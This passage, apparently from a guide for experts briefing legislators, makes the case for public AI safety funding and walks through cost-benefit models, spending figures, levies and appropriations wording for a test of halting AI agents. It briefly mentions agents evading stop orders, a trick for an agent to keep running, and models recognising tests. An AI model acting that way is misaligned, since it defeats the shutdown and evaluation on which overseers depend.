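An expert with a less sensitive warning faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Before a meeting, she should ask whether it will be classified and what she will be free to repeat afterwards. If she learns secrets, she may be unable to discuss the subject freely with legislators or journalists later, even if she had already worked out much of it herself. For the stop drill, she can say openly that nobody has tested the order on this network, and explain what harm a failure might do and who should run the test. If she knows a trick that an agent could use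 to keep running, she should give it only to the engineers who can block it.

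## Arguing that the public should pay for safety research

Safety research aims to make AI systems reliable, understandable and correctable, or to measure their dangers. A legislator who accepts the warning may still ask why taxpayers should fund it when the companies building the systems are rich. An expert has to show both that society spends too little on this research and that the government should make up the difference. Many of the usual arguments show only the first.

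| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | Anyone can use safety knowledge once somebody publishes it, so a company can't charge for most of the benefit | Companies produce too little, and government should pay for more |
| Externality | A disaster would mostly harm people outside the company, which weighs only its own losses | Companies take too little care, and government should correct this |
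| Independence | Regulators have to judge companies' safety claims, and can't if the companies control all the experts | Government should pay for experts of its own |
| Insurance | A catastrophe is uncertain but would be enormous, and research could make it less likely | Government should pay for the research in advance |
| Secrecy | Some tests need classified knowledge, which only governments and people they have cleared may use | Government has to run those tests |

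### Knowledge that anyone can use

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't reduce the amount available to others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Suppose a method for detecting when an AI model is lying would cost $50 million to develop and would save each of ten companies $10 million. Together they would save $100 million, but no single company would pay for the work.

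However, customers will pay for some safety research. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them working on safety, showed that people's judgements could be used to train an AI system. The technique later helped turn a program that predicts text into ChatGPT. Companies also pay for safeguards they need themselves. OpenAI's new safety monitoring takes about 20 per cent extra computing power, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

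The argument works better for research that no company can sell, such as a test that exposes the same flaw in every company's models. It also applies to governments, since China could use a method that American taxpayers had funded. Advocates can tell a senator who objects to this that an AI system that escaped control would endanger Americans just as much if it were Chinese.

### Harm to people outside the company

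An externality is a cost that falls on somebody who had no part in the decision. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in the test that led to the attack on it.

Competition makes the problem worse. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, the economist Charles Jones called the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does what seems best for itself and all of them end up worse off. A company that slows down alone can expect its rivals to carry on, so it would lose its lead without making the world much safer. Anthropic's share prospectus fits this description, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as saying that the company will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.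 They have a motive for saying so, because it excuses their employers, but it may still be true.

The externality argument is good evidence that companies take too little care, but a weak argument for spending taxpayers' money. When a factory pollutes a river, the government usually taxes the factory, fines it or orders it to stop, rather than paying for a filter. An expert who relies on this argument should expect the legislator to propose a levy on AI companies.

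### Experts whom companies do not control

A regulator that can't test a model has to trust the company that made it. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk staff's (Anthropic, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). That would be much better access than METR had at OpenAI. But the offer is voluntary, so the company can withdraw it. The White House has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to go easy on that client, as credit-rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis.

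Public funding frees experts from dependence on companies but may make them dependent on politicians. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US government's AI safety centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The independence argument therefore supports public funding only if it comes with some protection, such as fixed terms for the centre's leaders, a right to publish results, and long university grants that a minister can't cancel.

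Some expertise has to come from government. A company can't check by itself whether its model reveals how to build a nuclear weapon, because the knowledge needed to grade the answers is secret. Anthropic began working with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on such tests in 2024. This argument is probably the hardest of the five to dispute, but it is also the narrowest. It covers weapons, codes and intelligence about foreign AI projects, and has little to do with whether an agent obeys a stop order. It also doesn't settle who should pay. American nuclear power companies cover most of their regulator's costs through fees, and AI companies could do the same for classified tests.

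### Paying before the loss

Safety research is more like a sprinkler than an insurance policy, because it is meant to prevent harm and is worth buying only if it works. Insurance does nothing to prevent a fire, and it couldn't compensate anyone for human extinction. Briefers still often use the insurance comparison because everybody understands a premium.

A result from computer security gives a rough limit on what to spend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes work by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, who showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection is at most about 37 per cent of the expected loss, and often far less. The first precautions remove much more risk than the last. In the previous section's invented example, AI agents on a network caused an expected loss of $10 million a year, so by this rule the agency should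 spend at most $3.7 million a year on preventing it.

Applying the rule requires an estimate of the expected loss. That loss is difficult to estimate for a network, and estimating it for the whole human population requires putting a price on lives.

### What a 1 per cent risk is worth

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of a statistical life, which American agencies put at about $10 million and use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure reflects what people would pay to reduce a small risk of death, not what they would pay to save a particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

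Jones assumes for illustration that AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States, about $85,000. Jones estimates that $100,000 spread over 10 to 20 years would be 5 to 10 per cent of a person's income each year.

This sum applies only if the money would remove the whole risk. If research would only cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, it would be worth $10,000 a person.

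Jones's quickest way of allowing for this is to multiply three numbers:

> effectiveness × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP

The 180 is the value of an average American's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. The 0.01 means that raising spending by 1 per cent would lower the risk by 0.01 per cent of its level. Jones calls this figure plausible but doesn't derive it from any evidence about research.

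In the baseline case of his full model, the danger arrives after ten years and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter. The model gives no weight to future generations, and it assumes that people miss each dollar more as they have less left to live on. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade.

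The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions about effectiveness. The second and third columns are Jones's figures. The last two apply his simple sum to those figures, using GDP per person of $85,000 and valuing a life at $10 million.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending | Risk that remains | Cost per person over ten years | Value of the lower risk per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
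| Baseline | 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% | $134,000 | $33,000 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% | $106,000 | $43,000 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% | $61,000 | $7,000 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% | $50,000 | $7,000 |

The best budget is slightly lower if spending is more effective than in the baseline, because the job costs less, and it is also lower if spending is less effective, because the money buys less. If spending is five times less effective than in the baseline, the best budget in Jones's analysis is zero.

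The last two columns show that in every row people pay more than twice what the safety is worth to them at Jones's own value of life, and four times as much in the baseline. The baseline cost is also well above the Gordon–Loeb limit, which would be $37,000 for an expected loss of $100,000. This overspending seems to come from a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in years of income, but counts only one year of payments for a ten-year programme. With all ten years counted, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget would be zero.

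The assumed baseline effectiveness of safety research implies that spending $1 billion would lower the chance of extinction by about one in nine million. Because this baseline is only an assumption, it doesn't show that the research is worthless. The best unfunded research might do far better or nothing at all, and nobody has measured which.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in about 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent. Gilson's article reports the result as "at least 1%" of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, although it also mentions the zeros. These shares depend on the ranges that Jones chose, such as a risk between 0 and 2 per cent, and on the same units. If an expert quotes them to a budget committee, an economist there may already have checked them.

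Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similarly large number in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, even if the risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates. But that figure is for removing the danger completely, which no research programme can promise to do, and it comes from a model where advanced AI would otherwise bring enormous wealth.

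A break-even calculation is safer to use in a briefing. Spending $1 billion would cost each of about 340 million Americans roughly $3. At $10 million a life, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that they all die by at least about one in 3.4 million. The legislator can then focus on whether this particular programme could plausibly achieve that reduction.

The sum leaves out future generations, and an expert should probably leave them out too. Some philosophers argue that preventing extinction matters mainly because so many people might live later. Shulman and Thornley point out that this argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, so a democratic government can't use it to set policy. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

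None of this shows that the government should be the one to pay. Jones's model treats society as a single person deciding how much to spend. He raises the question of who pays only at the end, where he asks whether to tax GPUs, the chips that run AI, and spend the revenue on safety research.

### What everyone spends now

Estimates of current spending are incomplete. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million in 2017, and another of about $40 million in 2019 from donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct charity where it does the most good.

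The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 11 philanthropic funders, whose giving adds up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of these figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. More than half of the 2026 total would come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another $250 million would come from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. This reliance on a few donors is a better argument for public funding than the total is, because the field could shrink quickly if one of them lost money or interest.

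Companies publish less, but Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the company cautions that the share doesn't measure its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model. The week may also have been unusual.

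There seems to be no reliable total for government spending on safety research, but governments spend heavily on using AI. In July the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science, while expecting overall federal research funding to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made capital investments of $376 billion in 2025 and $497 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*. For every $700 those companies invested in 2025, philanthropists gave about $1 to AI safety. The comparison is rough because the investments include data centres for ordinary computing and the donations exclude the companies' own safety work.

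### The one-third proposal

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which *Science* published the following year, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They wanted this amount to be comparable to what the same organisations spent on making AI more capable.

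In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to the problem of controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024.

Anthropic's 6 per cent would have to rise more than fivefold to reach a third, although a share of computing power isn't directly comparable with a share of a budget. The more recent *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies commit a quarter of their computing power to safety once their models score 205 on an index of AI capability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. ptd based the 25 per cent on nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 per cent of capital costs.

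A nuclear plant's owner spends its safety budget on equipment that engineers already know how to build, such as containment domes and backup pumps. Nobody has an equivalent list of safety measures for AI. A target expressed as a fraction of spending is easy for a legislator to remember and repeat, but it doesn't specify what to buy, and a company can meet it by relabelling existing work.

### Making the companies pay

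The objection an expert will hear most often is "They made the mess, so they should pay." It is largely right, and the externality argument leads to the same conclusion. A levy has an advantage over liability because the government collects it before a disaster, whereas a company might be unable to pay for the damage afterwards. If the four technology companies keep investing at their present rate, their capital spending in 2026 will be about $700 billion. A 1 per cent levy on that spending would raise about $7 billion, nearly four times what philanthropists expect to give.

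A levy also makes the companies pay for the research without letting them choose it. A public body would do that and publish the results. The public-good and independence arguments therefore support a levy about as well as they support general taxation. One drawback is that the research budget would grow and shrink with the industry, so the government might hesitate to slow AI development.

Economists also disagree about who bears such a cost. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that needs more computing power for safety research. The company can take it from customers, who get less service now, or from the research that makes its AI more capable, which means customers wait longer for better models. Taking it from customers costs less if they would receive more than about 64 per cent of the computing power once the most advanced model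 is finished. Otherwise, slowing the capability research costs less. Gan notes that, according to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of its computing spending went on uses other than serving paying customers, which favours taking the computing power from research. Gan, too, assumes the effectiveness of safety research, so the model is better for comparing sources of money than for forecasting results.

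In the invented example of the stop drill, the agency should pay for its own drill as part of the cost of running AI agents, and the supplier should pay to make its stop control work. Public research money should go to a test method that every agency can use, because no agency or supplier has much reason to develop one for the others.

### Research that fails or backfires

Critics say that nobody knows which safety research works, and leading researchers partly agree. Bengio and his co-authors wrote in 2023 that they did not know whether technical work could solve the basic problems in time. This is a serious objection to spending $300 billion, but it has little force against a small programme that tries several approaches and drops those that fail. Legislators can start with a small budget, as the government did with uranium, and make further funding depend on early results.

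Gan's model gives some support to committing money early. Among the rules Gan tested, fixing the share for safety research before anyone knows how well it works has little downside, unless the research also makes AI more capable.

That exception matters because safety research has sped up AI before. The training technique behind ChatGPT made models more obedient but also far more useful, which drew more money into the AI race. Even specialists find it hard to separate safety research from work on capabilities. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) drafts a definition for a rule that would limit capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield would rather restrict some harmless work than let dangerous work through. If officials found the definition too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider removing the exemption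 for narrow safety research.

Safety research can help companies build more powerful models. A public funder can reduce this risk by asking each applicant how a company might use the results that way. Work on stop controls or on detecting break-ins is probably less risky than work on making agents follow complicated instructions. But no subject is entirely safe, and the attack on Hugging Face, for example, grew out of an evaluation.

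### Displaced money and competing needs

Public money may also replace private money. If companies and donors cut their own spending by 40 cents for every public dollar, a $1 billion programme adds only $600 million of research. Philanthropic giving may more than triple in 2026, so a sceptic can reasonably ask why the government should contribute now. An expert can reply by asking for things private funders can't or won't provide, such as classified tests, permanent government staff, or power to demand access to a model. Requiring companies to match a grant helps less than it appears, because they may count money they would have spent anyway.

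Other officials will say that the money would be better spent on present harms. The expert can't answer them with the value of a statistical life alone, because any programme that saves a life for less than $10 million is worth funding by that measure. The expert has to show that safety research would save more lives for the same money than the alternatives. Suppose a road-safety programme saves one life for every $1 million it spends, or 1,000 lives for $1 billion. AI safety research would match that only if $1 billion of it lowered the chance of 340 million deaths by about three in a million, which is ten times the break-even figure. It might well do so, but the road programme's benefit is easier to verify, because engineers can identify the junctions that need rebuilding and count the deaths afterwards.

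Some research helps with both kinds of harm. A method that shows why a model gave dangerous medical advice might also show why an agent ignored an order. The expert should claim this overlap only where it exists, because research on superintelligence will do little for someone rejected by a biased hiring program.

### Regulation instead of research

The last objection, from people more worried than the legislator, is that rules would achieve more than research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that companies may use to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use it to agree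 on something more lasting. In their illustration of a company's computing use, the share for research that doesn't advance capabilities rises from 4 to 11 per cent. A rule of this kind could therefore increase safety research without a public grant.

According to Hashim and colleagues, three proposals now before Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with its own evaluations and the power to block dangerous models. But models can recognise when they are being tested, so the regulator may approve dangerous ones. Research into better tests suits public funding because companies have little reason to pay for a test that could keep their own products off the market.

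An expert who can get either public research funding or a rule that gives outside testers access, but not both, should probably choose the rule. A larger research budget would not have entitled METR to more than its six days of access at OpenAI.

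## Turning the argument into a budget

A legislator who agrees to fund safety research still needs an agency to do it, an amount of money and a few lines of bill text. Suppose the expert who warned about stop orders now wants the US government to develop a standard test of whether an operator can halt AI agents. Getting from that idea to a first payment could easily take two years.

### Choosing an agency and a year

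The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays mostly for university research, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funds ambitious projects with a military use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests commercial AI models and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops ways to measure things. A stop test is a kind of measurement, so CAISI is the natural place for it.

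An official there could put the test in the agency's budget request. NIST sends its request to the Commerce Department, which sends its own to the White House budget office, according to the calendar in Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). The department's deadline for fiscal 2028 fell before October 2026, more than a year before that fiscal year begins. December 2026 is therefore late to get a new idea into the president's request, but early enough to take it to Congress.

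Congress often departs from the administration's budget request. For fiscal 2026 the administration wanted to cut funding in the commerce, justice and science bill by 18.2 per cent. The Senate committee proposed a slight increase over the previous year, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

### Sizing the request

In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He said it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required" (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The committee's chairman also favoured more money but did not want the amount to endanger the bill.

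An expert can help a member in that position by estimating the cost item by item, as the table does for the stop test. The quantities and the 20 per cent for overheads are invented, but the unit costs are based on published figures.

| Item | Unit cost per year | Quantity | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | $269,000 | 6 | $1.61 million |
| Servers with eight AI chips | $349,000 | 2 | $0.70 million |
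| Outside research projects | $270,000 | 4 | $1.08 million |
| Overheads and contingency | 20% of the above | | $0.68 million |
| Total | | | $4.07 million |

The top salary on the main federal pay scale was $197,200 in 2026, and the government's standard allowance for benefits in cost comparisons adds 36.25 per cent. For computing, the table assumes that servers run all year at $39.80 an hour, Amazon's advertised price in January 2026 for a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. The project cost is based on a £5 million fund from Britain's AISI, which offered up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The table converts pounds to dollars at an assumed rate of $1.35 to the pound.

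Doubling the price of computing would add about $0.8 million a year, while doubling the staff would add $1.9 million. The expert should therefore be most prepared to explain why she needs six people. She should also ask whether CAISI is allowed to hire them, because Obernolte's bill capped the number of "critical technical experts" at the centre. He proposed an amendment to remove the cap, but withdrew that one too.

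The budget doesn't include a secure room because the researchers can test agents on a made-up network that holds no secrets. A test involving nuclear or intelligence data would need one. No list price would be useful, because the cost depends on the building and on whether the agency already has a room the researchers can use. The expert should get a written estimate from the agency that would host the work, and leave that line of the budget blank until the estimate arrives.

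Three years of the stop-test programme would cost about $12.2 million. The yearly cost is about 40 per cent of what CAISI could receive in fiscal 2026, so the centre could not absorb it. But the president's request for fiscal 2027 would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million, and the programme would take about a quarter of that increase.

### Writing the text

Small differences in wording decide whether an agency has to spend the money. For fiscal 2026, Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, with "up to" $10 million of that for CAISI (Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*). Because "up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, NIST could have given CAISI $2 million and still complied.

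A clause for the stop test might read:

> Of the amounts made available for scientific and technical research, not less than $12,200,000, to remain available until expended, shall be for developing and publishing methods to test whether operators can halt artificial intelligence agents.

The phrase "until expended" lets NIST spend the money for as long as the research takes, while other programmes have a deadline. For example, the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 gives the International Trade Administration $590 million, of which $102 million "shall remain available until September 30, 2028", a year longer than the rest. The word "publishing" requires NIST to make the method public.

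If the subcommittee won't put the clause in the bill, it may put a sentence in the accompanying report. Report language usually isn't law, but agencies tend to follow it because the same committee decides next year's money. The sentence should still include a dollar amount. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, which accompanies a different spending bill, treats anything with a dollar amount in an act or committee report as a separate "program, project, and activity". An agency must then justify moving that money elsewhere.

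A letter from 26 organisations illustrates the problem with leaving out the number. On 21 April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies asked the House Appropriations Committee to maintain and increase funding for NIST and CAISI. They wrote to the right people, the leaders of both parties on the full committee and on the subcommittee for commerce, justice and science. But they named no sum, so a sympathetic staffer had no figure to copy into a draft. Three weeks later the committee approved a bill that would cut NIST's laboratory budget from $843.9 million to $725.4 million, slightly less than the president had requested. The letter may still have helped CAISI within that smaller total.

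### Finding a sponsor and a bill that must pass

Obernolte's committee can authorise CAISI's work but can't fund it. To get funding, the expert needs a member of the appropriations subcommittee, ideally one from each party, because a ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) often becomes chair when the majority changes. Any AI bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and need a new version, perhaps with a new sponsor. Zoe Lofgren, the Democrat expected to lead the Science Committee according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026), is an obvious person to approach about authorising the test.

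Congress often makes policy through the annual defence act. ARI says it helped shape both the House and Senate versions of the clause that became section 1535, on the Pentagon's AI steering committee, and helped keep section 1533 in the bill during the final negotiations. ARI is describing its own successes, but working on both versions makes sense because a clause in both chambers' bills is harder to drop.

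Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include testing procedures and security requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Once NIST has developed the stop test, an expert could ask the team writing the framework to adopt it, and this would need no new law.

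Congress must also pass spending bills, since agencies eventually have to shut down without them. Congressional negotiators agreed the fiscal 2026 bill covering NIST and NSF on 5 January 2026, more than three months into the fiscal year. The House passed it 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, and the president signed it on 23 January (fedbudgetguy, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*). The House committee approved its fiscal 2027 version by only 32 votes to 28 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026)). A final bill usually needs votes from both parties, so an expert whose clause is missing from a partisan House draft still has time to approach the Senate.

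### Surviving the negotiations

The two chambers' drafts can differ by billions of dollars. The table shows the NSF amounts from Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The group campaigns against science cuts, but its figures match those in the committees' own documents.

| Stage | NSF funding |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026, enacted | $8.75 billion |
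| Fiscal 2027, president's request | $3.96 billion |
| Fiscal 2027, House committee | $7.0 billion |
| Fiscal 2027, Senate committee | $8.83 billion |

The negotiators may settle anywhere between the House and Senate figures, or above or below both, and a small clause can disappear while they argue about the total. A clause that doesn't match in both bills is easy to trade away, so the expert should ask both subcommittees for the same wording and amount, and give each member a reason to defend the clause that suits that member.

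Fiscal 2027 also shows how long this can take. The Senate passed a stopgap before its August recess (Miranda, 2026, *Senate clears spending measure, leaves other major bills unfinished*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its commerce, justice and science bill only on 12 November, and the current stopgap expires on 11 December. Until Congress passes the full bill, the White House's $28 million for CAISI remains a request.

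### After the president signs

Even then, the agency may be slow to spend the money. NIST's calendar shows the executive branch reviewing the agency's spending plan after the fiscal 2026 bill became law. The Stand Up for Science Foundation reports growing concern in Congress that agencies delay or redirect research money, or fail to spend it.

Presidents can also withhold money through a "pocket rescission", in which they ask Congress to cancel it so late in the fiscal year that it expires before Congress has to answer. The Trump administration used this method in 2025 to withhold $4.9 billion of foreign aid. Senator Patty Murray regretted that the August stopgap left out limits on pocket rescissions, according to Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026). Money that remains "available until expended" has no such deadline, which is another reason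 to put those words in the clause.

Anyone can use the government's public spending database to check how much of each account an agency has committed. If NIST has committed almost none of the stop-test money by midsummer, the expert should tell the sponsor's staff while they can still ask why.

### What existing programmes cost

Britain uses fewer steps. In October 2025 its science department published plans for several years at once, with £66 million for AISI in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years (DSIT 2025). A year later the chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The extra money would raise the yearly budget to £100 million if spread over three years, or £80 million if spread over six, so anyone comparing AISI's budget with another country's needs to know the period.

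The table compares the main programmes. Some of the sums cover a whole agency, others only its safety work.

| Programme | Latest sum | What the money bought |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million planned for 2026–27, before the extra £120 million | Tests of leading models, and research grants |
| AISI's Alignment Project | £27 million by February 2026, some of it from companies | A first round of 60 research grants |
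| US CAISI | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Tests of American and Chinese models |
| US National Science Foundation | $8.75 billion for all its work in fiscal 2026 | Includes a small safety programme, which awarded its first $10.9 million in 2023 |
| DARPA | More than $4 billion a year for all its work, with no single line for AI safety | Free tools for testing whether an attacker can fool an AI system |
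| UK's ARIA | £220 million planned for all its work in 2026–27 | Includes Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on mathematical guarantees |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | CAN$50 million over five years from 2024 | Research grants and joint tests with other countries |

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is Britain's rough equivalent of DARPA. The Alignment Project funds researchers in several countries who study how to make AI systems do what people intend.

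AISI's planned budget of £60 million, or about $81 million at $1.35 to the pound, is about eight times CAISI's, although the American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's. The comparison is slightly unfair to the United States, because CAISI can draw on the rest of NIST's AI work, but even the full $55 million for that work is less than AISI's budget.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has used its money to produce findings that ministers can use. It found that two leading AI models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same hacking skills as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If a safeguard works only on closed models, ministers now have a rough idea of how soon people could get the same skills without it. It is much harder to tell how much the spending has reduced the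 danger itself, and counting grants or papers doesn't measure that.

### Authorised but unfunded

Congress can promise money for research and never provide it, as it did in 2005 with the search for smaller asteroids. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, it authorised about $17.8 billion for NSF in fiscal 2026, but it appropriated less than half of that. An outsider can spot this failure by comparing the authorised sum with the appropriation for the same programme and year. If Obernolte's bill became law and the next spending bill again gave CAISI "up to $10 million", the centre would have a legal basis but half the money envisaged in the law.

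### Ordinary work under a safety label

*Budget 2026*, a newspaper article by Koopman (2026), reports that Healey announced more than £700 million for "AI safety and British tech firms". The new money for AISI was less than a fifth of that. The rest included chip design, an investment fund for British companies and cyber defence. Some of this may make AI safer, but a legislator who remembers only the headline will think that safety research is much better funded than it is.

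American budget totals can mislead in the same way. NIST's budget rose by $690 million in fiscal 2026, but $663 million of that paid for projects that individual members of Congress had chosen, and NIST's own laboratories lost $13 million. MacKenzie, in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, welcomed the total as a "major increase" for the agency. The same bill gave $30 million to the National AI Research Resource, which provides computing power to researchers and students. Obernolte says they need it to develop "safe and trustworthy AI", but they could also use it to make AI more capable.

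Even CAISI's requested increase is only partly for safety. NIST says the money would speed up innovation and promote the "global adoption of American AI", as well as pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats. Its budget slides don't mention loss of control.

The list of funded projects is a better guide to a programme than its name. An outsider can ask of each project whether any possible result would show that an AI system is unsafe. A project to make chatbots answer faster would fail this test, while a drill in stopping an AI system would pass. Some good theoretical research would also fail, so a failure should prompt a closer look, not an automatic complaint.

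### Dependence on companies

Healey's package included £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for their models, twice the government's contribution. Credits cost a company less than cash and tie the laboratory's work to that company's products. If either company raised its prices or withdrew a model, the laboratory might have to redesign its research.

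AISI also relies on developers for access, and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. It has still published a detailed account of what Anthropic's Mythos 5 did in the July tests. Outsiders can look for reports like that one, which name a company and include findings it would rather not read. The terms of access also matter, and if the agency won't say whether a company can delay publication or end the arrangement, the public should assume the company can.

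### Short money for long research

A doctorate in AI takes about five years, and few good researchers will leave a secure job for a one-year grant. When Congress approves a budget late, agencies have less than a year to spend it. The fiscal 2026 bill became law with just over eight months of the fiscal year left, and an agency that has to spend its money by the end of September may choose whatever it can buy quickly.

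The date after "remain available until" in an appropriation shows how long the agency has to commit the money. The length of grants and job contracts is a better guide to how long researchers can count on funding. A programme can have money that never expires and still hire people for a year at a time, because nobody knows whether Congress will provide another instalment.

Britain's four-year plan is better in this respect, but DSIT describes its figures as a guide and can move money between years or cut programmes that underperform. The £60 million a year for AISI was also meant only to "maintain current operations", and a flat sum would have bought less each year because of inflation.

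### When governments change

CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from its name, and Obernolte's bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A new name doesn't necessarily change the work, so an outsider should compare the list of tests before and after the change. The request to cut NSF by 55 per cent is a more obvious warning, although both chambers' committees rejected a cut that deep. The Senate committee was also alarmed that the administration had dismissed the entire National Science Board, which oversees NSF.

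A programme's legal basis affects how easily a new government could end it. CAISI has no law of its own, which is why Obernolte wrote his bill. AISI is a directorate of DSIT, so a minister could close it without a vote in Parliament. ARIA is safer because the 2022 Act that created it bars ministers from dissolving it for ten years, although the Act does not protect its budget.
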